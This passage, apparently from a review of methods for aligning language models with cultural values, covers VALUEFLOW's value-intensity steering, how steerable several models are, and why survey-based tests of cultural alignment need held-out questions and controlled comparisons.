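### Direction from a theory, content from texts

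Survey researchers' theories can also be useful without their data. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's, as coordinates for a model's replies. Each target pairs a value with an intensity from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). Value FULCRA, by contrast, recorded only whether a reply supported or opposed a value.

Kim and colleagues collected up to 10,000 short texts per value to show what different intensities look like in words. Language models compared the texts in pairs, and a statistical model converted the results into scores from −10 to 10. For benevolence, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scored 8.5, and one about failing to help an old woman up scored −7.5. The developer can then state the target directly or show the model three texts with suitable scores and let it infer the value.

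They chose comparisons because direct ratings were unreliable. When several models rated the same text, their ratings conflicted 48 per cent of the time on whether it supported or opposed the value. Ranking the texts reduced this to 29 per cent, which is still high.

Ten models then wrote short replies to 500 prompts, such as whether to donate money to charity or keep it for a luxury. Another model scored each reply by ranking it among texts from the collection. Some models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed their replies a good deal, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet barely changed on benevolence even when told to reject it. Conformity scores hardly changed in either direction. Security scores mostly fell, probably because the models already gave security a high priority. Nie and colleagues had similar difficulty raising values.

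When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the one at +2 largely determined the result. Replies based on Ana's whole profile might therefore express her benevolence but not how she trades it off against security.

These tests at least measured written replies, and people agreed with the collection's ordering of pairs of texts 85 per cent of the time. But Kim and colleagues derived profiles for 22 American groups from poll answers, then tested the profiles by predicting more poll answers. Profiles based on Schwartz's values raised the average accuracy for three models by 0.7 to 4.6 points.

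The texts make a coordinate such as "benevolence +2" more concrete, but what counts as benevolent depends on the models that ranked them. A text about rescuing prisoners or ignoring an old woman doesn't show a chatbot how to treat someone who doesn't want to lend money. Ana's survey answers could provide the coordinates, and she could give them content by supplying the texts herself, including her reason for preferring the refusal.

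### Keeping the survey for testing

A developer who trains a model on a survey and then tests it on the same questions learns very little about the model. A spreadsheet of Jordan's average answers would get a perfect score on that test, but it couldn't advise anyone. Testing on new respondents doesn't help much, because the spreadsheet would also predict the average answers of another sample of Jordanians.

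Holding back some of the questions is better, but related questions can still reveal the answers to them. The cultural map behind the value personas includes questions about the importance of God and signing petitions, while the test includes religious attendance and joining boycotts. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* holds back a question about men as political leaders, but the personas in the prompts already include an index partly based on that question. The paper acknowledges this overlap and notes that none of its test questions are about economics, so the results don't show whether the training works for that subject.

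A stricter test would hold back every question on some subjects, and an even stricter one would use a different survey. Even then, a model might do better only because it has learned how people use rating scales, and its written opinions might not change, as they seemed not to in Jo's experiment.

Survey results are more informative when a developer trains on rated conversations or written principles and keeps the survey out of training. A change in the model's answers is then a side effect of training, and it can reveal a shift that people rating individual replies would miss, such as the model becoming less religious in its outlook. The developer also has to avoid using survey scores to choose among trained models, since that would make the survey a target again.

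The comparison works only if nothing else changes. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* tests each question with ten prompt variants per tone. It also records test dates, because companies can update the models they host without notice. A developer needs similar precautions before attributing a small change to the training.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey statistics as a measure of cultural alignment, regardless of how models score. This objection is strong when the survey is the only test, but weaker when people from the culture also judge the model's replies and the survey only suggests what to check.

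The two kinds of test can also disagree for a good reason, as they probably did when Huang, Liao and colleagues trained a model on principles from members of the public who wanted it to be impartial. Developers should show such a model's replies to the people who wrote the principles before correcting it.
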